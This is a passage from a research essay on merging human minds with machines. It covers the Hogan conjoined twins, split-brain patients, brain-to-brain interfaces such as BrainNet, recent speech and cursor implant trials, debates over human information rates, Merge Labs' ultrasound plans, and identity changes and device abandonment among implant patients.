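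Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) drops Hanson's assumption that minds are hard to redesign. People might save effort by handing over more and more mental tasks to standard software modules that were not conscious. Those who handed over more would outcompete the rest, until the economy was full of activity but no one was conscious of any of it. Alternatively, minds might stay conscious but give up humour, art, games and love. Bostrom thinks some of these evolved partly because they were hard to fake. Dancing well, for example, showed that a person was healthy. If people could prove their abilities with a reliable certificate, dancing might no longer be worth the effort.

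A small difference in growth rate would be enough for one group of uploads to vastly outnumber another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that uploads that spend all their income on copying themselves double in number every month, while those that spend some of it on music and friends multiply by only 1.9. If both groups start out the same size, the first will outnumber the second by about 22 to one after five years and 470 to one after ten. This can happen without the music lovers changing their minds or declining in number. They will lose their political influence if every copy has a vote, but they could lose everything only if property rights fail and the others take over the computers they run on.

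Bostrom's scenarios also assume that consciousness and play make a mind less competitive. Nobody knows whether this is true of consciousness, and a mind that never played might be worse at having new ideas. If the most productive minds turned out to need curiosity and friendship, selection would preserve both.

His proposed safeguard is a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making authority at the top, which could be a democratic government. It could tax the most ruthless competitors or limit copying, and no rival could punish it for doing so. It would have to form before the competitors became too strong to control. Creating a singleton would also be dangerous in a world with brain implants, because a government that had no rivals and could detect disloyal thoughts would be extremely hard to remove. niplav cites an essay by Jack (2020) that examines whether brain interfaces could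 contribute to a stable global dictatorship.

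## Cases and experiments in which brains are joined

Nobody has yet used a machine to merge two minds. But one pair of sisters grew up with a natural connection between their brains, surgeons have cut the main link between the two halves of some patients' brains, and researchers have sent simple signals from one nervous system to another. These cases give some idea of how much people can share without becoming one person.

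### The bridge between the Hogan twins

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in British Columbia in October 2006, are joined at the head, and a thin band of tissue appears to run from one girl's thalamus to the other's. The thalamus relays most information from the senses to the rest of the brain, so a signal from one girl's eyes or skin could plausibly reach her sister's brain too. *Fetal MRI findings in conjoined twin pregnancies* cites a review that found joined brain tissue in about 30 per cent of twins joined at the head. But the Hogans' neurologist, Juliette Hukin, said in HuffPost's *Ten Years In The Life Of Conjoined Twins* that she knew of no other living twins who remained joined with a connection like theirs.

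Philosophers often cite the twins as proof that people can share experiences, although most of the evidence comes from journalists and documentary makers. *Shared consciousness and asymmetry*, a philosophy paper about the case, says nobody had done a controlled study when it was written.

The best-known test took place when the girls were two. Their neurosurgeon covered Krista's eyes, attached electrodes to her scalp and flashed a strobe light at Tatiana. The electrodes picked up a strong response over the area of Krista's brain that handles vision, and the test also worked when the girls swapped roles. *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (Dominus, 2011) reports that the results were unpublished and that some neuroscientists consider such recordings too imprecise to show which part of the brain is responding. The surgeon himself said only that one girl "might be seeing what the other one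 is seeing" (*A piece of their mind*, Maclean's). The test is fairly good evidence that a signal crosses the bridge, but weaker evidence that Krista saw a flash, because brains also respond to things people never consciously see.

The hospital ran a longer series of tests in 2011. *Tatiana and Krista go to school* (Maclean's, 2011) quotes the twins' mother as saying the tests showed that Tatiana can see through both of Krista's eyes, while Krista can see through only one of Tatiana's.

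Hukin also tried a simpler test. She handed Tatiana a toy turkey out of Krista's sight and asked Krista what it was. Krista answered, "Robin?" Hukin thought this was extraordinary, but the neuroscientist David Carmel suggested to Dominus that Krista might have felt small movements of her sister's body and linked them to a familiar toy. A long series of randomly chosen objects, presented by someone who didn't know what they were, would help rule out that explanation. During five days with the family, Dominus saw each girl name toys that only her sister could see, but at other times they failed.

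The evidence is stronger for some abilities than for others.

| What the twins seem to share | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | Scalp recordings and informal tests by doctors | No controlled study, and body movements might give clues |
| Touch | Each can point to where someone is touching the other, on film and in front of a reporter | No controlled study |
| Taste | Tatiana grimaces or gags when Krista eats ketchup or pickles | Tatiana may know what her sister is eating |
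| Pain and mood | They cry together, and their mother has never seen only one of them happy | Close sisters often upset or cheer each other |
| Movement | Each can move some of the other's limbs, and a documentary reported supporting brain scans | The documentary did not say exactly what the scans measured |
| Silent thoughts | The twins say they talk in their heads, and their family believes them | Nobody has tested it |

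In *A case of shared consciousness* (2020), the philosopher Tom Cochrane suggests a good test of the last claim. He would ask the girls to agree silently on a number between one and a thousand and then say it at the same moment. If they were choosing at random and could not communicate, they would match about once in a thousand attempts.

The link may also vary over time. Tatiana had a serious seizure in 2015. Her grandmother told Maclean's, in *'God made it so they would never have to be alone'*, that Krista cried out that she could not feel her sister and thought Tatiana was dead. Their mother said the twins still shared sight afterwards, but their silent conversations came and went.

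### One pain or two

Suppose someone strokes Krista's cheek and both girls feel it. They might share a single sensation, or Krista's sensation might cause a matching one in Tatiana. Only the first would be shared experience in the strict sense. Their descriptions cannot show which is happening, because the girls would say the same things if they had two sufficiently similar sensations.

Cochrane argues that Krista and Tatiana probably share some experiences, and that pain is the clearest case. Neuroscientists have found no single place in the brain where everything comes together to become conscious, so he infers that each part of an experience occurs wherever the brain processes it. Some important processing of pain happens in the thalamus or before signals reach it. If Krista injures her arm, her brain does this early processing and Tatiana's brain uses the result. That part of the pain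 would then be a single pain that both girls feel, even if they differed in how well they could locate it or what they wanted to do about it.

One objection is that activity in the thalamus may not be conscious by itself. Some theories hold that it becomes conscious only through wider activity in the brain, and most of each girl's brain is separate from her sister's. If so, the twins would share an unconscious signal but each have her own pain. Cochrane replies that the process that makes a sensation conscious could be widespread while the sensation itself stays in the thalamus. He adds that copying the sensation elsewhere would be wasteful, and that evolution usually reuses what is already there. His argument makes a shared pain a serious possibility, but it relies on a disputed account of consciousness, and brains may well make some wasteful copies. A decisive test would try to change how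 one girl's pain felt without changing the other's. Scientists cannot yet do this precisely enough, and trying it on the twins would be far too invasive.

Even when they share a pain, Tatiana and Krista need not lose track of who is who. During one headache both girls cried, and Tatiana later said that it had happened to "both of us". *Shared consciousness and asymmetry* argues that Tatiana could know directly that she was in pain, but had to rely on her past experience that their pains usually go together to know that Krista was too. If their pains stopped going together, she would still know about her own.

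In another incident, Tatiana fell while sledging and hurt her bottom. Krista said afterwards that she had felt it but it had not hurt, and that she had cried because her sister was hurt. If she described this correctly, the sensation crossed the bridge without its unpleasantness. Her reason for crying also suggests that the bridge had not replaced ordinary sympathy.

### How far the twins remain separate people

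The twins' family finds it insulting to ask whether they are one person or two. Krista is the more aggressive, and their mother calls Tatiana more light-hearted. One can sleep while the other is awake. They sometimes fight, although each blow hurts them both. When they were four, Dominus heard Krista announce, "I am just me," and Tatiana immediately said the same.

Cochrane points out that none of this strictly proves that the girls have two streams of consciousness, because a single stream might conceivably contain two personalities. He thinks the best evidence for two streams is that each girl seems able to control some limbs that her sister cannot. It would be far-fetched to explain this as the work of a single mind.

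Sharing sensations has not given them the same preferences. At a restaurant, Krista bit into a piece of chicken and Tatiana began to cry, calling it "too yucky". Krista insisted it was delicious and tried to push it into her sister's mouth, and Tatiana sobbed that she wanted to get away. If both girls were tasting the same chicken, they had a good deal of phenomenological unity but very little rational unity. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that linked people would all come to want the same things, though it also shows how unpleasant a link can be for someone who can't turn it off.

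Their mother finds she cannot discipline one twin without disciplining the other, so both go into time out even if only one started the trouble. Dominus also had the impression that when the girls were tired, Krista sometimes took charge and Tatiana gave way. This was only one visitor's impression, but it recalls the worry that one partner in a linked couple might come to dominate the other.

The twins are an imperfect guide to what would happen if a device joined the brains of two adults. The twins' brains have adapted to the bridge since before birth, whereas the adults' brains would have developed separately. The bridge is also thin, and a much larger connection might make two separate personalities less likely.

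### What happens when surgeons divide a brain

The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of fibres between the brain's left and right hemispheres. Surgeons have sometimes cut it to treat severe epilepsy. Researchers can study the reverse of merging in these "split-brain" patients by asking whether one mind becomes two when most of the connection is cut.

Zohny and Savulescu describe the classic experiment. A researcher shows a word on the left side of a patient's field of view, so that only the right hemisphere receives it. Because the left hemisphere usually controls speech, the patient says they saw nothing. But their left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, picks out the object that the word names. When asked to explain the choice, the patient may make up a reason. In another case, researchers questioned each hemisphere of a boy about his future. The left hemisphere's answer was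 draftsman, and the right's was racing driver.

*Hemispheric disparity theory* sets out the puzzle as three claims that cannot all be true: each person has one mind, which an integrated brain produces; splitting the brain produces two separate conscious experiences; and the experience that patients report is largely unified. Roger Sperry, who studied split-brain patients, rejected the third claim and thought they had two minds. Schechter, in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*, also holds that some human beings have more than one conscious mind. The philosopher Tim Bayne instead thinks the remaining connections deeper in the brain are enough to preserve a single stream of consciousness.

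The experiment shows that information reaches one hemisphere without reaching the other, but the right hemisphere might process the word unconsciously. However, the right hemisphere also makes choices and answers questions, which people normally treat as signs of a mind. The patient's sincere report of feeling whole doesn't rule out such a mind, because the hemisphere that gives the report cannot describe experiences it has no access to.

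On an intermediate view, consciousness can be partly unified. If a patient feels afraid while each hemisphere sees a different picture, the fear might be experienced together with each picture, even though the two pictures are not experienced together. Cochrane believes something similar about the twins, who might share a pain while each has other experiences of her own. Few philosophers accept partial unity. Its critics say that nobody can imagine what it would be like, but the same is true of being two streams of consciousness at once.

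A recent case suggests that the brain's hemispheres can work together through a small connection. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (2025) describes a patient, BT, whose surgeon cut all of the corpus callosum except a small part at the rear. In tasks that normally reveal a split brain, BT did about as well as people whose corpus callosum was whole. Two brains might therefore not need a very large connection to merge. But BT's hemispheres had worked together for years before the operation. People born without a corpus callosum also have relatively few problems, because their brains learn to use other routes. The effect of a link may depend as much on how the brains have learned to use it as on its size.

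### From Warwick's arm to linked rats

In Warwick's 2002 experiment, surgeons took two hours to implant an array of 100 electrodes, four millimetres across, in a nerve in his arm. The experiment did not join two brains, but the array could both record signals from the nerve and stimulate it. Warwick used it to drive a wheelchair and to control a robotic hand over the internet between New York and Reading. Stimulation of the nerve let him sense how much force the fingers were applying. He also received signals from an ultrasonic distance sensor.

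Warwick and his wife then exchanged simple signals between their nervous systems, which he calls "a form of telegraphic communication". His account doesn't say how many signals they sent or how accurately they were received, so readers can't judge how well the link worked. The comparison to a telegraph is right, though, because whether the implant carried a signal from his wife, a robot or a distance sensor, Warwick felt a stimulus and had to know what it stood for.

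Experiments on animals went further, because researchers could put electrodes in the animals' brains. In 2013 Miguel Pais-Vieira and colleagues linked rats in pairs, using activity from one rat's brain to stimulate the other's and guide its choices. They later connected several rats into a network that solved computing problems, including a forecasting task based on weather data from a local airport. Jiang, Stocco and colleagues (2018), in *BrainNet*, note that the rats knew nothing about the task or about one another. In another experiment, three monkeys jointly moved a virtual arm through a computer that combined their brain signals but sent nothing back into their brains.

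These groups could produce a single result without any animal understanding the group's aim, much as transistors can add numbers without understanding arithmetic. Such a network might look like one agent from the outside yet have almost no unity of experience.

### The first links between human brains

Researchers have mostly avoided surgery in experiments that link human brains. They record the sender's brain activity through electrodes on the scalp and stimulate the receiver's brain with magnetic pulses from a coil held against the head. In a link that Rajesh Rao and colleagues demonstrated in 2013 and published in 2014, a computer detected one person's intention to move and sent a pulse to the part of another person's brain that controls movement, which let the pair complete a simple task. Such a pulse can help produce an action, but it does not convey the sender's reasons for wanting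 it.

Carles Grau and colleagues also reported a link between human brains in 2014, but it did not let the participants respond to each other. In 2015 Andrea Stocco and colleagues had pairs play a version of "20 Questions", in which the receiver chose questions on a touchscreen and the sender's brain signals supplied the answers. Jiang and colleagues say that every human link up to and including their own carried only one bit at a time, enough to distinguish yes from no.

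### Three people playing one game

BrainNet, which Jiang and colleagues built at the University of Washington, linked three people at once. Fifteen volunteers formed five groups, each with two senders and a receiver, who sat in different rooms. They played a simplified version of Tetris in which the only decision was whether to rotate a falling block. The receiver made that decision, but only the two senders could see the gap the block had to fill.

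A sender answered "yes" by looking at a light flashing 17 times a second, or "no" by looking at one flashing 15 times a second. A computer identified the light from the sender's brain activity and then sent a magnetic pulse to the back of the receiver's head. The pulse for "yes" was strong enough to make the receiver see a brief flash of light, and the pulse for "no" was too weak to do so. After both senders had answered, the receiver looked at similar lights to choose whether to rotate the block. The senders saw the result and could send a correction before the block landed.

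The sample was small, but the groups got an average of 13 out of 16 trials right (81.25 per cent), well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They did this even though the software was set to reverse one sender's answers in 10 of the 16 trials. Receivers gradually learned to rely on the other sender.

The senders conveyed very little information. In each group, two senders each answered twice in each of 16 trials, so the receiver got 64 one-bit signals during the game. Receivers did not always follow these signals. On a scale where 1 means perfect communication, the link between a sender's answers and the receiver's decisions scored 0.336 for the reliable sender and 0.051 for the unreliable one. The reliable sender therefore conveyed about 11 bits over the whole game, roughly enough to specify two letters of the alphabet.

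The receiver's experience also had little in common with the senders'. A sender saw a block, a gap and a flashing light, and formed an opinion about what to do. The receiver saw a flash, or nothing, and had to remember that a flash meant "rotate". A message on the receiver's screen identified the sender, because the flash itself did not. The group had a little rational unity, because its members pursued one goal and made a decision together, but the link gave them no detectable phenomenological unity.

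The flash in BrainNet would have been the same if a computer had chosen the answers. Lyreskog points out in *How Brain-to-Brain Interfaces Will Make Things Difficult for Us* that people using such links need not know whether their partner is a person or a machine. BrainNet's players knew they were working with other people only because the researchers had told them.

The survey *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026) still uses BrainNet as its example of linked brains. It describes proposals for an "Internet of Brains", which would let human brains communicate directly and think together, and an "Internet of Thoughts", in which people and AI systems would exchange thoughts, emotions and knowledge. According to the survey, faster wireless networks should make such ideas practical. But BrainNet was held back by two delays that a faster network would not shorten. Its equipment took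 up to ten seconds to read a sender's answer, and safety rules required eight seconds between pulses to the receiver.

A shared experience would probably require a very different kind of connection. *Mindmelding* describes two connections in a thought experiment. The first would carry signals from one person's optic nerves into another person's visual system. The recipient would see through the other person's eyes, but might have a separate experience of the view, as two people do when they watch the same film. The second would branch every bundle of fibres leaving one person's temporal lobes, at the sides of the brain, and connect the branches to matching places in the front of the recipient's brain. It would also need many links between the thalamus and the cortex. *Mindmelding* argues that the recipient could then experience the other person's conscious representations.

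## What trials of brain implants show

Dozens of people now have implants that connect their brain to a computer, though nobody has built a link that lets two people share an experience. Many thousands more have electrodes that stimulate their brain to treat Parkinson's disease and other conditions. Nearly all of these people are patients who hoped to regain an ability or relieve a symptom, and they know better than anyone what it is like to live with a brain implant.

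### From electrodes to sentences

Speech implants record from parts of the brain that control the mouth, tongue and voice box. When a man who can no longer speak clearly tries to say "pear", neurons there still fire in a pattern typical of that word. Electrodes pick up their signals, and a program called a decoder estimates which sounds he is trying to make. Researchers train the decoder by asking him to try to say sentences they have chosen, so they know which sounds each pattern should match. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a system that makes a new estimate every 80 milliseconds. A language model then finds the words that best fit the sounds, and a synthesiser can speak them in a copy of his old voice.

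Cursor implants work similarly, but the decoder estimates where the user wants to move the cursor and when they want to click. Neuralink's device sits in the skull, and a surgical robot inserts its flexible electrode threads into the brain.

The language model matters because decoders make many mistakes. In a 2023 trial by Francis Willett and colleagues, the decoder got about 20 per cent of speech sounds wrong. After the language model corrected the decoder's output, 9.1 per cent of words were wrong when the participant kept to a vocabulary of 50 words, and 23.8 per cent when the vocabulary was 125,000 words. Khanday, Gonzalez-Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Intracortical Speech Decoding from Neural Activity*, used no separate language model, and their system got 23.8 per cent of individual characters wrong. The systems differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not show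 exactly how much a language model adds, but it suggests that language models are partly responsible for the fluent sentences in recent trials.

### Why reading is ahead of writing

Writing to the brain means stimulating it so that the person senses, feels or does something. This technology is in some ways older and more common than reading from the brain. More than a million people have received cochlear implants, which stimulate the nerve for hearing, and deep brain stimulation has treated Parkinson's disease for decades. But the pulses in deep brain stimulation change how a whole region behaves, and they cannot give anyone a particular thought. Speech implants convey much richer content, but only out of the brain. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* notes that they give the user no feedback through stimulation.

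Reading from the brain is easier than writing to it, partly because a decoder can work with incomplete data. Recordings from a few hundred neurons may be enough to guess a word, and the language model can correct many of the errors. To produce a particular perception, engineers would have to activate the right cells in the right order, but a pulse from an electrode usually spreads to many cells at once. They would also have to know what those cells do in that person's brain.

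Sending simple signals into the nervous system does help people. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues stimulated the touch area of a paralysed man's brain whenever the robotic arm he was controlling gripped something. His typical time to pick up and move an object fell from about 21 seconds to 10. In 2025 Frank Holz and colleagues reported on a light-sensitive chip placed under the retina of people who had lost their central vision. Of the 32 who completed a year, 26 could read noticeably more of an eye chart.

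Writing a skill into the brain would be much harder. Boxuan Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, considers copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles, senses and way of correcting mistakes, all of which developed through practice. Stimulation might help someone learn the piano faster, but Jiang sees little prospect of uploading the ability all at once. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge would be easier.

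### Speed and accuracy in recent trials

The best speech results come from a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute, talked with his family and friends, and kept a full-time job. When researchers gave him sentences to say, the system got more than 99 per cent of the words right.

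Everyday use was less accurate. He rated 92 per cent of his sentences as at least mostly correct, and *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) points out that these include sentences he had corrected himself. The hours of use include idle time. At 56 words per minute, his nearly two million words would have taken about 580 hours, which is still far more use than in a laboratory demonstration.

Other patients may not do nearly as well, and the people who most need a speech implant may be the hardest to help. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* also covers a 2026 trial with a participant who had been unable to speak for a long time, was almost completely paralysed and depended on a ventilator. With a vocabulary of only 50 words, the system got 22 per cent of words wrong. In the best test with an unrestricted vocabulary, it got nearly half wrong.

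Researchers measure cursor speed in bits per second, which depends on how quickly and accurately the user hits targets and how many targets there are. Tyler Singer-Clark and colleagues reported 2.9 bits per second in 2025 for a man whose electrodes were in a speech area. Neuralink said in 2024 that its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, had reached 8, while its engineers managed about 10 with a mouse. On a different test, *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reported 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for a mouse and less than 0.5 for Brainfingers, which reads signals through a headband. The tests are too different for an exact ranking, but good implants seem to be approaching the speed of a mouse, while the headband is far slower.

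In November 2026, Neuralink said that the US Food and Drug Administration had let it begin a "pivotal" trial called LINK, a late-stage study meant to provide the main evidence on whether a device is safe and effective. More than 30 people had taken part in the company's trials by then. Dent (2026), in *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*, and Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reported the decision. Silverman stresses that regulators have approved the trial, not the implant, and says Neuralink did not announce how many people would take part or how long the trial would last.

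*Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces* describes a person with late-stage ALS who used a brain implant at home for about seven years without major technical failures. But Arbaugh lost much of his signal within weeks of his operation because many of the implant's threads had slipped out of his brain. Neuralink then changed the software, which more than restored the lost performance.

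### When software helps decide what the user meant

As well as correcting words, AI can help people move a cursor or a robotic arm. In 2025 Johannes Lee and colleagues gave an AI "copilot" to people controlling a cursor through electrodes on the scalp. The copilot estimated which target the user wanted and helped steer the cursor towards it. A paralysed participant hit targets at 3.9 times his previous rate. With a second copilot he also used a robotic arm to move blocks, which he could not do alone.

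The participant in that experiment still chose the goal. The user's role is less clear when AI suggests what to say. Bradford Smith, the first person with ALS to receive a Neuralink implant, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 about a friend who wanted a present for a girlfriend who loved horses. A chatbot offered Smith several replies, and he chose one that recommended a bouquet of carrots, an idea he found creative and funny. The computer spoke the reply in a copy of his voice, and his friend could not have known from hearing it that Smith had not thought of the joke himself.

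Jiang argues that in such cases a decoded signal becomes someone's own expression only when the person selects, recognises and authorises it. This standard is sensible because people think of many words that they decide not to say. Erin Kunz and colleagues showed in 2025 that implants could sometimes decode speech that participants only imagined. They also tested a safeguard in which the system ignored inner speech until the user imagined an unusual password, which it recognised more than 98 per cent of the time.

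If Smith had to approve each word, he would communicate very slowly. Approving whole messages at a glance would be faster, but he might come to accept replies that only roughly matched what he meant. People who use predictive text on phones face the same choice, but they can usually type the message themselves if they dislike the suggestions.

In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle complains that copilots can also leave people with little control over their own actions. Angle's company, Paradromics, makes implants with many electrodes, so it benefits if patients want detailed control. But the complaint is reasonable, because a woman who wants to paint might not be satisfied with a robot that paints well on command.

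### Whether people think at ten bits per second

Musk expects implants to carry a megabit per second within a few years. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, doubt that this would let anyone communicate much faster, because they estimate that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister reach this figure by counting the possible actions a person chooses among in a given time, ignoring differences that do not matter, such as how hard someone hits a key. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. A fast typist produces 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second, which is about 10 bits per second.

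Slow fingers do not seem to explain why people process information so slowly. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One champion took in an arrangement worth 65 bits in about 5.5 seconds, or 11.8 bits per second, although this stage required almost no movement. By contrast, the light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

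The same arithmetic gives a rough comparison between implants and ordinary communication. The table's figures for text and speech are based on five characters per word and one bit per character. The cursor scores come from a different kind of test.

| Activity | Speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implant that decodes handwriting, 2021 | 90 characters per minute | 1.5 |
| Cursor controlled from a speech area, 2025 | | 2.9 |
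| Average typing among 168,000 volunteers | 51 words per minute | 4.3 |
| Speech implant used at home, 2026 | 56 words per minute | 4.7 |
| Arbaugh's Neuralink cursor, 2024 | | 8 |
| Fast typing | 120 words per minute | 10 |
| Recommended speed for a spoken presentation | 160 words per minute | 13 |

The man with the speech implant already communicates slightly faster than the average volunteer typed. At the speed of a spoken presentation, he would be almost three times as fast as he is now, but a healthy person can reach that speed by talking. Zheng and Meister say that Musk could just use a telephone. They call the feeling of having far more to say than one's mouth can express "the Musk illusion", and suggest that it arises because a person could do any of a thousand things in the next second and so feels able to do them all at once.

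The estimate of 10 bits per second is very rough. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. It includes a figure of 39 for speech in 17 languages, three times their estimate from the speed of English presentations. Part of the difference comes from how much context researchers use to predict what comes next, since a listener who can guess the end of a sentence learns less from hearing it. Even 50 bits per second is only one twenty-thousandth of a megabit per second.

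Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk and recover from a trip, and that including them would give a far higher figure. But he called the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. His objection therefore matters much more for controlling a robotic body than for exchanging ideas with an AI.

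Angle objects that people care about experience as well as decisions. He imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture requires a one-bit decision. A paralysed player could say "left" and let a robot throw, but would miss nearly everything that makes the game fun. Angle also points out that a device may have to record a lot of data to extract a few bits, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read a short number plate. Both are good reasons to build better implants, but neither is evidence that better implants would make people think faster.

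The most important uncertainty is whether people have a faster stream of thought that they cannot express. All the measurements come from people using their ordinary senses and bodies, and Jiang accepts that the speed of any such stream is an open question. But Jiang expects further gains to shrink because a person still has to form and confirm each intention. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador likewise told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit. No trial has yet given a healthy person an implant and tested whether they reason faster.

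### Merge Labs and the plan to do without electrodes

Merge Labs launched publicly in January 2026 with $252 million from OpenAI and other investors. Sam Altman is a co-founder in what OpenAI calls "a personal capacity". According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company wants to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes".

It hopes to do this with ultrasound, which can reach many centimetres into the brain, while Neuralink's threads reach only a few millimetres. Ordinary functional ultrasound detects the firing of neurons indirectly, by picking up the increase in blood flow to active neurons. Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, says that the method can distinguish details about a tenth of a millimetre across. But the blood takes one to two seconds to respond, which would make it hard to steer a wheelchair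 or hold a lively conversation.

Merge Labs therefore wants to add proteins to neurons that would make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound. It has not said how it would deliver them. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* presumes that it would use gene therapy, which would make the user's own cells produce the proteins. No existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain, and a large enough dose for one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. A user could easily take off an ultrasound helmet but might have no way to remove the altered genes, so a device without electrodes could be harder to give up completely than one that surgeons can take out.

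The parts of this plan are at very different stages. Researchers have used functional ultrasound on people during brain surgery and, as Mineault (2026) notes in *Functional ultrasound imaging from scratch*, on a patient who had a piece of skull replaced with material that lets sound through. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain*, published in June 2026, includes a detailed picture of blood vessels taken through an intact skull. This is a real advance in imaging through the skull, but the picture doesn't show what someone is thinking. Zhang says that ultrasound systems that both read and stimulate the brain are still at the proof-of-concept stage, and that nobody knows whether years of exposure would be safe.

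No one has published results from a person using a Merge Labs device. The company's first device might sit under the skull, on the membrane that covers the brain, and a later one might be fully external. Merge Labs plans to start with patients and eventually serve as many people as possible. Its co-founder Sumner Norman says that "restoration and augmentation live on a continuum". Another co-founder, Alex Blania, expects the work to take many years, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI sets out to compete with Neuralink's 'brain chips'* says it will take decades.

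OpenAI says that brain-computer interfaces "will create a natural, human-centered way for anyone to seamlessly interact with AI". Here "human-centered" seems to mean easy for people to use, which is much less than the human-centred outlook requires. OpenAI also expects AI to "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. The noisier the signal, the more the AI has to guess, and if the interaction is seamless, the user may not notice the guesses. OpenAI would profit if more people used AI more often, so its description is closer to marketing than to a research finding. The claim would be easier to believe if users could see and reject the AI's guesses, and if the device kept working for people who stopped using OpenAI's products.

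### Changes in the sense of self

The man who used a speech implant for two years could converse and work again, which most people with a human-centred outlook would welcome. His trial measured communication and did not try to find out whether his values had changed. Evidence about how implants affect the self comes mostly from interviews and case reports, many of them on deep brain stimulation.

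In 2006 Michael Schüpbach and colleagues published interviews with 29 people who had received this treatment for Parkinson's disease. Their movement had improved greatly, but 19 said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. One felt like a machine and had lost his passion. Eran Klein and colleagues (2016) interviewed people who had received stimulation for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder, and one could no longer tell which feelings were their own and which came from the depression or the device. But when Sanneke de Haan and colleagues (2017) interviewed 18 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, some said the treatment had made them more themselves.

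Stimulation can also change what a person likes. Mariska Mantione and colleagues (2014) describe a man of about 60 who had never cared much for Johnny Cash. After surgeons put electrodes near the reward system of his brain, he began to listen to Cash and almost nobody else. When the battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. This is unusually clear evidence because the preference appeared with the stimulation and disappeared without it. His doctors had not intended the change, and nobody had persuaded him to like Cash. A new taste in music is harmless, but a device that can change one preference by accident might also change a more important one.

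In a much more serious Dutch case from 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues treated a 62-year-old man with Parkinson's disease. When his stimulator was on, he could move well but became manic and spent recklessly. His judgement returned when it was off, but he was then confined to bed. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. Asking him then was a good solution, because the stimulation could not have caused his approval. Doctors could not do the same with a device that nobody could switch off.

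Even an implant that only reads brain activity can affect how people see themselves. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues (2019) interviewed six people with epilepsy who had tried a device that warned them of coming seizures. One woman, who had lived with severe epilepsy for decades, could take medicine before a seizure and gained the confidence to do far more. She said of the device, "It became me." Others felt distressed and less in control. For some people, a constant reminder of their illness may be worse than not knowing when a seizure is coming.

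Users' sense of control over their actions seems to depend partly on whether the results match their intentions. Andrea Serino and colleagues (2022) tested this with a paralysed man whose implant moved his own arm by stimulating the muscles. They sometimes made the arm do something he had not tried to do. He felt more in control when the movement and the sensations matched his intention. This is reassuring about accurate devices, but it also strengthens the worry that people could mistake an AI's choices for their own.

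### The dispute over how common such changes are

In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018), Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found very few first-hand studies to support the claim that deep brain stimulation changes people's personalities, though philosophers often write as if this were known. Many articles relied on the same few striking cases, and some on speculation. Gilbert and his colleagues still considered the possible changes an important concern and called for better ways to measure them.

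This criticism is convincing about how often changes occur. Schüpbach's high rate, 19 out of 29, comes from a study with no comparison group. Parkinson's disease can itself alter mood and motivation, and so can the reduction in drugs that usually follows the operation. Someone who has been ill for years may feel strange because they are suddenly well, and a husband who has been a full-time carer may no longer know what his role is. Interviewers and patients may also mean different things by "personality".

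None of this explains away the man who liked Johnny Cash only when his stimulator was on. One good case like his is enough to show that such an effect is possible, but the studies so far have not established how common it is, which would take a large comparison.

### When a patient loses a device

The woman who said that her device had become her lost it when its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money and she had to have it removed. She and her husband offered to remortgage their house to buy it. Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook discussed her case in 2023 and asked whether removing such a device against a person's wishes could violate human rights. If Clark and Chalmers are right that tools can be part of a person, her loss was closer to an injury than to the end of a rental agreement. Her grief shows that an implant can matter to someone in a way its contract does not cover, but it does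 not prove Clark and Chalmers right, because people also grieve for homes and animals.

People can lose the use of an implant even if it is never removed. Second Sight, which made an early retinal implant, stopped supporting it after more than 350 people had received one. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in 2022 that some users' vision had failed with no prospect of repair. Zheng and Meister say that patients of the major companies in this field now carry abandoned hardware in their eyes. Arbaugh kept his implant when its threads slipped, but he feared for a time that he would lose what it had given him.

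A patient with an implant may depend on one company for software, spare parts and the few engineers who understand the device. Better contracts could help, for example by requiring the maker to set aside money for long-term care or to release its software if it closes. The problem would be worse for someone who had merged more deeply with a machine. A phone user can switch to another phone, but someone whose memory relied on a company's chip might have to accept whatever terms the company offered.

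### What patients can show about healthy people

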